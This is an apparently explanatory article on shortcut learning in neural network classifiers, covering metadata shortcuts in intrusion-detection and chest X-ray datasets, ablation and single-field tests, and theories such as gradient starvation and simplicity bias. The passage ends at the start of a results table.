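# Shortcut learning from metadata in neural network classifiers, and what feature-ablation tests show

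## Metadata shortcuts and the tests used to find them

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. Shortcut learning occurs when it comes to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its dataset. Many such features come from metadata, such as a message's sender address, the time of a recording or the mark of a particular hospital's scanner, and they may track the label closely in one dataset but not at all in another. A neural network stores its decision rule in thousands or millions of numerical weights, so researchers can't simply read off which features it uses. They test for shortcuts instead, often by ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the input and measuring how performance changes.

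A small example comes from network intrusion detection, the task of distinguishing attacks from ordinary traffic. Each row of this invented table summarises one connection on an office network.

| Source address | Destination port | Start time | Bytes sent | Duration (s) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.5 | 443 | 09:02 | 5,120 | 3.1 | benign |
| 10.0.0.7 | 53 | 09:10 | 74 | 0.1 | benign |
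| 10.0.0.5 | 80 | 09:31 | 18,400 | 12.0 | benign |
| 10.0.0.8 | 443 | 09:47 | 2,300 | 1.4 | benign |
| 10.0.0.66 | 80 | 14:01 | 310 | 0.2 | attack |
| 10.0.0.66 | 22 | 14:03 | 1,900 | 2.5 | attack |
| 10.0.0.66 | 80 | 14:05 | 18,100 | 11.6 | attack |
| 10.0.0.66 | 443 | 14:09 | 2,250 | 1.5 | attack |

The rules "attack if the source address is 10.0.0.66" and "attack if the time is after noon" each classify all eight rows correctly, but neither contains any information about what an attack does. The columns that describe behaviour are much less help, because no single cut-off on bytes or duration separates the labels. For example, the 09:31 connection and the 14:05 attack moved nearly the same number of bytes in nearly the same time. A classifier that uses the address rule gets a perfect score on these rows but will miss attacks from any other machine. After someone cleans 10.0.0.66 and returns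 it to service, the classifier will also raise an alarm at every web page its owner opens.

Metadata can also narrow down the label in real benchmarks. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) audited a dataset of 3.6 million connections recorded on a test network of small internet-connected devices. Excluding attacks that intercept and forward other machines' traffic, 677,429 of 680,865 attack connections (99.5%) came from a single address. The dataset's makers recorded the benign background traffic first and then each type of attack in its own time window, so a timestamp also narrows down the label.

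### Packets, flows and encryption

Computers send data over a network in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the data itself, and headers, which hold the information needed to deliver it. The headers include the internet (IP) addresses of the sending and receiving machines, and port numbers that identify the program on each machine. Servers listen on conventional ports, such as 443 for encrypted web pages and 53 for looking up the addresses of websites. The port on the user's side is usually a temporary number that the operating system picks for each connection. Much traffic uses TCP, a protocol whose headers also carry sequence numbers, for putting packets back in order, and sometimes timestamps.

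A flow is all the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for reporting flows, describes the traditional way of grouping packets by five shared values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. This groups packets from only one direction of a conversation, but many datasets join both directions into one record. The record also includes measurements such as bytes and duration. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public collections, lists eleven fields common to most flow datasets. Five of these (the start time, two addresses and two ports) describe where and when a connection took place.

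Encryption makes classifiers rely more on such fields, because it makes the payload unreadable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bias in the Shadows* that a classifier identifying the application or malware behind an encrypted flow has only headers, timing and similar side information to work from. The name of the requested server, a useful clue, often remains readable, because TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides most of the opening exchange between two machines but not that name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, specifies an extension that encrypts the name too.

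### Shortcut, core feature, metadata field

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Later work has built on this definition. To demonstrate the idea, they trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing on images that broke the arrangement, because it had learned the positions.

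At least three rules fit the training images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new images made in the same way, but only the shape rule still works when the objects change position or size. Geirhos and colleagues call shape the intended feature here. It is also called the core feature, meaning the part of the input the classifier is supposed to use. They add that what counts as intended depends on the observer, and that a network cannot infer it from the training data.

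Here, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data drawn the same way, but fails when an incidental correlation it relies on is gone. A metadata field records who made or sent an example, or where, when or how they did so, rather than its content. This information can be in a separate column or in the example itself, such as in the pixels of an image. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

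*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, formally distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut appears when a trained model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds do appear more often against water, for example, but the background is irrelevant if the aim is to recognise the bird. Others come from the way people collect data, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. The attacker's address in the table is of this second kind, because whoever built the dataset launched every attack from one machine.

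### Why a random test split does not reveal a shortcut

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them and measure performance on the rest. Statisticians call the resulting test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training set. This test exposes a model that has only memorised individual examples, but it does not detect shortcuts, because shuffling puts the accidental pattern in both the training and test sets. Whichever attack and benign rows from the table above are held out, the attack comes from 10.0.0.66 and the benign flow does not, so the address rule still scores 100%. Adding a million rows from the same recording would not change that score.

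In the training data, either position or shape is enough to solve the star-and-moon task. *Shortcuts*, The Gradient's plain-language companion to the paper, points out that there is therefore no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. Which rule the network learns depends on each feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract and use it). The i.i.d. score is the same whether the network learns position or shape.

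Splitting a dataset at random can itself create shortcuts. If an experimenter shuffles individual packets, packets from one flow, with the same addresses and ports, end up in both the training and test data. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examined ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a widely used dataset of application traffic, by reducing every flow to its source port, destination port and protocol. On average, 87% of these combinations occurred with only one application, and the flows with those combinations held 78% of all packets. Many of the combinations probably have little value outside the dataset, because the user's port is usually temporary, but they become useful to a classifier when packets from the same flow are in both the training and test data.

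A grouped split puts all examples from one flow, host, session or site in either the training data or the test data, so a classifier cannot gain test accuracy by recognising groups it saw in training. This does not work for a dataset where all the attacks come from one host, such as 10.0.0.66, because grouping by host leaves either the training data or the test data without attacks. Roy and Minu kept each recording file whole when splitting their data, but they still could not establish how their detectors would generalise across other parts of a network, because nearly all the attacks shared one source.

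### Label leakage and legitimate context

A field that predicts the label suspiciously well may be a case of label leakage rather than a shortcut. In label leakage, the field contains the answer or was computed from it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted hypertension from features that included the use of hypertension drugs. The model would not have that information for a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial. Roy and Minu removed 17 of their dataset's 98 columns before training to prevent this kind of error. One was a start time taken from the ground-truth annotations, which record what really happened and are the source of the labels.

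Researchers define leakage differently. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) repeats an older definition by Kaufman and colleagues, under which leakage is information about the target that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. Kapoor and Narayanan include any spurious relationship that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data, and their examples include pneumonia models that fail at a new hospital. Under their definition, most metadata shortcuts are leakage. The narrower definition is worth keeping because it distinguishes a column computed from the answer, which no version of the model should use, from a source address, which some versions might.

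Goldschmidt and Chudá report that makers of network datasets commonly label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. A classifier that relies on addresses and times therefore reproduces the labelling procedure, including its mistakes. If an infected machine sends a harmless message during an attack and the procedure labels it malicious, a classifier that relies on the address is marked correct, while one that recognises the message as harmless is marked wrong. Wang and colleagues accordingly group addresses, ports and server names as "data-leakage identifiers".

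The same fields may also be legitimate context, meaning that they will still predict the label where the classifier is used. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, illustrate spurious correlation with an intrusion detector that learns an IP range instead of attack patterns. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. They also note that a spurious correlation in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and recommend defining the objective in advance. Wang and colleagues argue that a server name can be valid evidence of which application is running but fragile evidence of malware, because malware writers can change it. They would allow such fields in a controlled industrial network with a static layout. Whether a field is a shortcut therefore depends partly on the classifier's intended use,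 and experiments on the dataset alone cannot settle it.

### Macro-F1

Most of the tests compare scores, and the choice of score matters for traffic data. On 99 benign flows and one attack, a program that always answers "benign" is 99% accurate. Many researchers therefore report Macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes. The always-benign program has an F1 of about 0.995 on benign flows and 0 on attacks, so its Macro-F1 is just under 0.50. Always guessing the most common class scores even lower when there are many classes. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) reports a Macro-F1 of 0.006 for this strategy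 on CESNET, a dataset of encrypted traffic.

A score that weights classes equally does so only for the classes that have been labeled separately. Roy and Minu use two classes, benign and attack, so a detector could miss all 223 brute-force flows among their 741,907 attack flows with hardly any effect on the score. Strict splits can also leave classes without test examples, as happened to six of fifteen applications in one of the splits in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*. The evaluation leaves such classes out of the average because scoring them as zero would reflect the split rather than the model's performance.

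### Three questions, and a test for each

An experimenter who suspects that the source address is a shortcut can ask whether the field predicts the label in this dataset, whether this trained model uses it, and whether a model trained without it would do worse. The small table shows that the answers can differ. The address predicts the label perfectly, and if a network has learned the address rule, its reliance on the address (how far its outputs depend on it) is total. But a new network trained without the address column can use the time of day instead and still score 100%. The start time is a proxy, a remaining field that carries the same information as the removed one. An experimenter who saw only the unchanged score might wrongly conclude that the address had never mattered.

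Roy and Minu removed six host identifiers, including the addresses, and retrained their neural network. Its Macro-F1 went from 88.66% to 88.65%, even though the attacks were concentrated on one machine. A model can evidently perform about as well without the identifiers on that benchmark, but the comparison does not show whether the original network used them. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, ran several diagnostics on the same traffic fields and concluded that the diagnostics "are not interchangeable".

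In a single-field test, researchers train a model on one field alone to see how well that field predicts the label. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* uses such models to check the benchmark itself, arguing that if a model trained only on an identifier scores nearly as well as the full model, the benchmark is not measuring traffic analysis. Wang and colleagues screen fields with less computation by calculating the statistical dependence between field and label, without training a classifier. They treat strong dependence as necessary for a shortcut but not enough to prove one.

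Retrained removal tests whether a model would do worse without a metadata field. The experimenter deletes the field from the training and test data, trains the model again and compares the scores.

Researchers can test an existing model in several ways to find out whether it uses the field. In a test-only alteration, they change the field in the test data without retraining the model. A lower score suggests that the model relies on the field, though Yu and colleagues caution that part of the drop may come from giving the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. Researchers can also use test data where the metadata no longer predicts the label, such as traffic from other hosts or scans from another hospital. This shows how well the model performs without the correlation, but a new site usually differs in other ways too. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed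 to a single output. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict the field's value from a network's internal activations, but a network may carry that information without using it for its answer.

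## Why training favours easily extracted features

The network that told stars from moons could have used shape or position, and it used position. To study why, researchers build datasets with deliberate shortcuts, controlling how well each feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (its availability). They then train a network on the data and measure which feature it uses. They have found that much of the preference for easily extracted features comes from gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

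### How one feature can starve another

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Classifiers often use logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. If the label y is +1 for an attack and −1 for a benign flow, and the network's output is f, the loss on that flow is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The product yf, called the margin, is positive when the output has the right sign and grows with the network's confidence in the correct label. Each flow's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(yf)), which is 0.5 when the output is zero, just under 0.05 at a margin of 3, and close to 1 for a confident mistake. A flow that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has little further influence on training.

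Suppose each of 100 flows has two features. The shortcut is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95 flows. The core feature matches the label in all 100, but its values are only +0.1 or −0.1. The model is f = w_s·x_s + w_c·x_c. Both weights start at zero, and each update adds four times the average pull.

| Updates so far | Shortcut weight w_s | Core weight w_c | Pull on w_s | Pull on w_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
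| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.051 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 0.63 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The first update raises the shortcut's weight nine times as much as the core feature's, because the shortcut has ten times the scale and is only slightly less reliable. The model then classifies 95 flows correctly from the shortcut alone. Those flows now contribute much less to the gradient for either weight, so the core weight's gradient falls to a fifth of its initial value within ten updates. By then, nearly half of that gradient comes from the five flows that the shortcut gets wrong. The model keeps misclassifying those five until 0.1·w_c exceeds w_s, which takes about 600 updates. Without the shortcut, it would classify all 100 flows correctly after one update.

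If the shortcut matched all 100 labels, as the attacker's address did in the small table of connections, there would be no exceptions to correct the model. The ratio of the two weights would stay at 10 to 1, and the core feature would supply about 1% of the output however long training lasted.

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two features of unequal strength that share training examples. The proof covers very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear in their weights, trained with logistic loss and a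 penalty on large weights.

The effect also appeared in an experiment with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

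Pezeshki and colleagues tested the starvation account on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network had to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and only 10% of the time in testing. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. Replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs raised accuracy to 68.4%. The new penalty stops the network from becoming so confident about colour that the other gradients vanish. The network still used colour when an image contained nothing else, but it had also learned shape, as the starvation account predicts. However, the researchers tuned the penalty using the test environment. Colour was also the more predictive feature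 in training, so a preference for it doesn't by itself show that easy extraction matters.

### Simpler features win even when they predict less

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested whether a network would rely on a simple feature over more complex ones that were equally or more predictive. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece, while a "slab" feature needs several because its positive and negative examples occupy alternating bands.

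One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had a single linear feature and many five-band slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled the values of selected features among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling every slab at once had no effect. The networks could still learn the slabs, because accuracy was again 100% when the linear feature was deleted before retraining. Testing the linear feature by deleting it and retraining would therefore have shown no loss, even though the original networks depended on it completely.

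In another dataset, the linear feature was only 95% predictive, while each of several seven-band slabs was 100% predictive. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on new data and fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help. The preference for simplicity reduced accuracy even on data drawn the same way as the training set.

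They found the same pattern in images that joined an MNIST digit to a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this task with a method that treats the top-ranked directions in a network as its most important features, and reports that networks then do use the photograph.

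Gradient starvation explains what happens to the slower feature once a network has learned the faster one, and simplicity bias is the claim that networks learn simpler features faster. But researchers disagree on what makes a feature simple. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several competing definitions, including the number of straight pieces, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how easily a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network.

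### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, used the broader notion of availability instead of choosing a definition of simplicity. They noted that feature strength in the starvation theory mixes predictivity with availability, and built a data generator that controls the two separately.

The generator assigns each example a label y of +1 or −1 and draws two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on y·μ_s or y·μ_c. In the main experiments, their covariance within each class was 0.6. The best guess of y from either number alone is that number's sign, so a feature's predictivity is ρ = Pr(y = sign z). Setting μ to 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and setting it to 1.04 gives 0.85.

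The network receives these two numbers combined into a list of 100 numbers, x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c, where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The multiplier α is the feature's amplification, which represents a wider numerical range or repeated copies of the same information. The second form of availability is nesting, in which the generator passes a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network. A classifier must in effect undo these layers to recover the feature.

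Hermann and colleagues measured reliance by testing each trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and comparing its decisions with those of two rules, one using only the shortcut and the other only the core feature. The reliance score runs from −1 for complete dependence on the core feature to +1 for complete dependence on the shortcut. Some use of the shortcut is justified because it carries information. For example, when the predictivities are 0.85 for z_s and 0.9 for z_c and the covariance is 0.6, the optimal classifier gives z_c about two and a half times the weight of z_s. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the model's reliance score minus the optimal classifier's.

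When the core and shortcut features both had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Bias toward the shortcut increased with the number of layers when the core predictivity was fixed at 0.9, the shortcut predictivity at 0.85 and the amplification ratio at 64. In a separate comparison with equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with nonlinear units had more bias than networks with linear ones. Networks also relied more on a shallowly embedded feature than on a deeply embedded one of the same amplitude.

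In a version with images, they drew a circle whose colour encoded the shortcut and a square whose colour encoded the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and varied the circle's area. The bias towards the circle increased with its area. When the circle was four times the square's area, the network relied more on the circle than the square, even when the circle was less predictive.

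Real photographs gave a similar result. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on pictures where the background didn't match the bird. These changes also reduce the information in the background, so they isolate the effect of availability less cleanly than the tests on synthetic data do.

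### Why linear networks lack this bias

Hermann and colleagues used a kernel to explain how linear and nonlinear networks differ. The kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. As a two-layer network becomes very wide, its training approaches regression with a fixed kernel. The resulting prediction is a weighted sum of basic patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions.

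In a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. If the examples in each class lie close together, this kernel has only one relevant pattern, proportional to the dot product of x and Aμ, where μ holds the two class means and A multiplies each by its amplification. Hermann and colleagues asked how rescaling one feature changes the prediction function, after dividing out the function's overall size. With only one pattern, rescaling can only multiply the function by a constant, which the division removes. The sensitivity to each feature is therefore zero, whatever the amplifications.

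The units in a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In the approximation that Hermann and colleagues used, the network's kernel has two patterns: the linear pattern from before, and one that depends on the length of x and the squared cosine of the angle between x and Aμ. Rescaling one feature turns the vector Aμ, which changes the weights of the two patterns by different amounts. The prediction function then changes shape as well as size, so dividing out its size does not cancel the effect.

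In this calculation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and class mean, a·μ. If both features are equally predictive, that is the more amplified one. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, their means are 1.04 and 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature when its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

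This proof uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel and assumes very small variation within each class. The difference between the two sensitivities first appears in the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The result is consistent with the worked example. The linear model there shifted to the core feature after about 600 updates, and the theorem describes a fully trained function, whereas a real training run may stop much sooner.

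### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue, which sets how quickly training fits that pattern. With squared-error loss, the error along pattern i shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλ_i·t), where λ_i is the eigenvalue, η the learning rate and t the training time. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, its error therefore shrinks by the same factor in a tenth of the time.

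Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used this to explain shortcuts that arise because most training data share an attribute. In the version of Waterbirds they used, for instance, 95% of waterbirds appear against water. They modelled such data as large clusters of typical examples and small clusters of exceptions. For a linear network, they proved that patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so training fits them first.

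Larger clusters can also keep more influence after training ends. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster that holds a share π of the data receives a final weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. If typical clusters each hold 45% of the data and exceptional ones each hold 5%, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09 when the variance is 0.5. When the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance nearly disappears. Lim and colleagues therefore consider Hermann and colleagues' assumption of small variance risky for real data.

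The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best possible linear fit to unbalanced data, and that fit may itself depend heavily on the common attribute. Hermann and colleagues measured only the reliance beyond what an optimal classifier would show.

Lim and colleagues also examined the penalty on large outputs that had worked on Colored MNIST. As the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error loss would give, and that boundary can still favour the shortcut. Overconfidence on easy examples is therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning.

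They trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and found that the labels it actually followed matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did, though they identified the followed labels by inspecting its test predictions by hand. They list further limits. The proofs cover linear networks and idealised clusters, and the eigenvalue result assumes infinite width. Moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but lowers its final weight, so eigenvalues may misjudge a feature's influence after training. Their availability measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

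### Data, training order and optimiser

Early training matters because the feature that a network learns first reduces the gradient for the rest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that a network learns the spurious feature first when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. A network can therefore learn a less reliable feature first if that feature is strong enough, as in the worked example.

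*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested how the order of training data affects shortcut learning. A small convolutional network learned to name the shape in images that combined four shapes with four textures. After ordinary training on data in which texture nearly always matched shape, it was right on 5.6% of images where the two conflicted. Training first on images with random textures raised this to 81.2%. Blurring or otherwise degrading the early images while keeping the link between texture and shape helped less, so the benefit came mainly from making texture less predictive at the start.

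The amount of data can change the preference too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. A rule's total description length is the length of the rule itself plus the extra bits needed to correct its errors on each of N examples. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.2 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter total up to 10,000 examples, and the shape rule does beyond that. On digits with planted colours and watermarks, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data much as this account predicts. More data does not always help, because with enough of it, memorising a large set of watermark patterns also shortens the total. And if a short rule makes no errors, as with a single attacker's address,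 no amount of similar data will favour a longer rule.

Training settings also affect how strongly a network favours easily extracted features. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and the digits later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, while smaller training batches reduced it. Their theoretical explanation assumes that separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the core feature have already formed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that, in deep linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest components of the data first, whereas spectral gradient descent, the idea behind the optimiser Muon, learns all of them at the same speed. The order in which features emerge therefore depends partly on the training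 algorithm.

### Planted patches in three kinds of network

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three architectures on four image datasets. They put a white 4 × 4 pixel patch in every training image, at a position that depended on the class, and then tested the networks on images with and without it.

All the networks scored almost perfectly with the patch and much worse without it. The gap was largest for vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and learn how the tiles relate, and smallest for convolutional networks, which scan the image with small local filters. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, fell in between. Higher learning rates and longer training increased the gap. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) expanded the comparison in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility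 in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, adding shortcuts based on brightness. Vision transformers without information about the position of each tile made almost no use of the real image content when a shortcut was present.

This ranking may not hold for other tasks. In the shape-and-texture experiment, a small vision transformer scored 3.8% on conflicting images, close to the convolutional network's 5.6%. Paren compared MLPs with transformers on strings of bits, where each feature was the parity (odd or even) of the bits at a hidden subset of positions. The transformers coped better than the MLPs with noisy labels but had more trouble learning complex features. Architecture was not the only difference, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

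### Deliberately skewed chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, ran a similar experiment with medical images, using attributes from patients' records as the potential shortcuts. They first tested whether a network could identify these attributes from an X-ray. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Among 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, the network's AUROC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for high body mass index and 0.97 for having a pacemaker. The network could also detect differences in how software had processed the images.

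They then trained networks to diagnose heart failure on data in which one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, and tested them on patients for whom it did not. When the attribute was sex, the AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on a similar number of unskewed examples. For pneumonia, the same skew reduced the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 in one large public collection of X-rays and from 0.82 to 0.63 in another. The skew is the most likely cause of these drops, because the researchers created the correlation themselves and kept the training sets similar in size.

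The pacemaker was an exception. The network could detect it almost perfectly, but skewing the data towards it did not lower the score. Few patients had one, so the estimate is imprecise. The result still shows that a diagnostic network won't necessarily use a field just because it is easy to read from an image.

Jabbour and colleagues also reduced the effect by training a network on large X-ray collections and then on unskewed pneumonia labels, freezing everything except its last layer, and training that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. With data skewed by age, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The images evidently contained signs of heart failure that the network had not learned to use in ordinary training, although some of the improvement may have come from the additional X-rays.

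### Addresses and timestamps as available features

These experiments used synthetic data and images, and none measured the availability of an address or timestamp column. The claim that such columns are often highly available is therefore an inference, based mainly on how little extraction they need. A source address has its own column or a fixed place in a packet header, whereas an attack's behaviour may be visible only in a combination of sizes, delays and directions across many packets. If a classifier reads raw packets, the address is also repeated in every one, which resembles the amplification Hermann and colleagues produced by copying a feature.

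Differences in scale could add to this. A timestamp in seconds since 1970 is now about 1.8 billion, while the durations in the small table run from 0.1 to 12. Many researchers rescale every column to a similar range before training, which removes any advantage from scale. Without rescaling, a larger scale does not always make a column easier to use, because such large numbers can also make training unstable.

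How easily a classifier can use an IP address depends on how the software represents it. As a single integer, 10.0.0.66 is 167,772,226, only 61 more than 10.0.0.5. Rescaling a column that also contains addresses from across the internet would make these two machines almost indistinguishable. If each address has its own yes-or-no column, one weight is enough to identify the attacker. An attack spread over thousands of addresses would require a much longer rule, comparable to memorising the watermark patterns of Marty and colleagues.

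Timestamps vary in the same way. In the small table, every attack came after noon, so one cut-off was enough. If benign traffic had continued after the attacks, the attacks would have occupied the middle of three time bands. A decision tree can isolate that band with two cut-offs at any scale. A linear model cannot isolate it from the raw time alone, and a neural network has to learn a nonlinear function of time.

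## Training a model on the metadata alone

A single-field test measures how well one field, such as an address or a port, predicts the label. This is simple to measure, unlike how easily a network can extract the field. An experimenter trains a new model on that field alone and scores it on test data containing only that field. A high score means that a classifier could do well on that dataset using nothing else. It does not mean that the field is a shortcut, because a core feature should also predict the label.

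### The best possible score from one field

For a field with separate categories, such as a port, the two classes' distributions set an upper limit on the score. Suppose half the flows are attacks and half are benign. Let p(v) be the share of attacks that have the value v, and q(v) the share of benign flows that do. A model that sees only this field must give the same answer for every flow with the value v, so it does best to name the class in which v is more common. It is then right about ½·max(p(v), q(v)) of all flows through that value, and adding up the values gives

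accuracy = ½ Σ max(p(v), q(v)).

The larger of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b + |a − b|), and p and q each add up to 1. The sum therefore simplifies to

accuracy = ½(1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|.

TV is the total variation distance between the port distributions of attacks and benign flows. It is 0 if both use every port in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no port in common. This invented example has four ports.

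| Destination port | Share of benign flows | Share of attacks | Difference | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | benign |
| 53 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | benign |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | attack |
| 22 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | attack |

The differences add up to 1.4, so the total variation distance is 0.7 and the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + 0.7), or 85%. The rule correctly flags 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of benign flows.

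With balanced classes, the score is easy to interpret because guessing gives 50%, but it doesn't show how well the rule would work on a real network. If one flow in 100 were an attack, the rule would raise about 21 alarms per 100 flows, and only one alarm in 23 would be genuine.

The formula also needs the true distributions. In a small sample, it overstates how well a field with many values predicts the class. If every flow in the sample had a different source port, the two classes would not overlap and the formula would give 100%, although a model would have learned nothing about ports outside the sample. Scoring a trained model on held-out flows avoids this error.

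### Ten intrusion datasets classified by port

Researchers often delete IP addresses before training an intrusion detector because they know the addresses would reveal the labels. Many keep the destination port because some attacks target particular services. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) tested how well the port alone predicts the label in ten intrusion datasets.

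The researchers deleted every column except the port and the label, merged all attack types into one class, and set aside flows from the larger class until the two classes were the same size. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, on 80% of the balanced flows and tested it on the other 20%. Each forest had ten trees with at most 16 levels. The scores are averages over ten runs.

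| Data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
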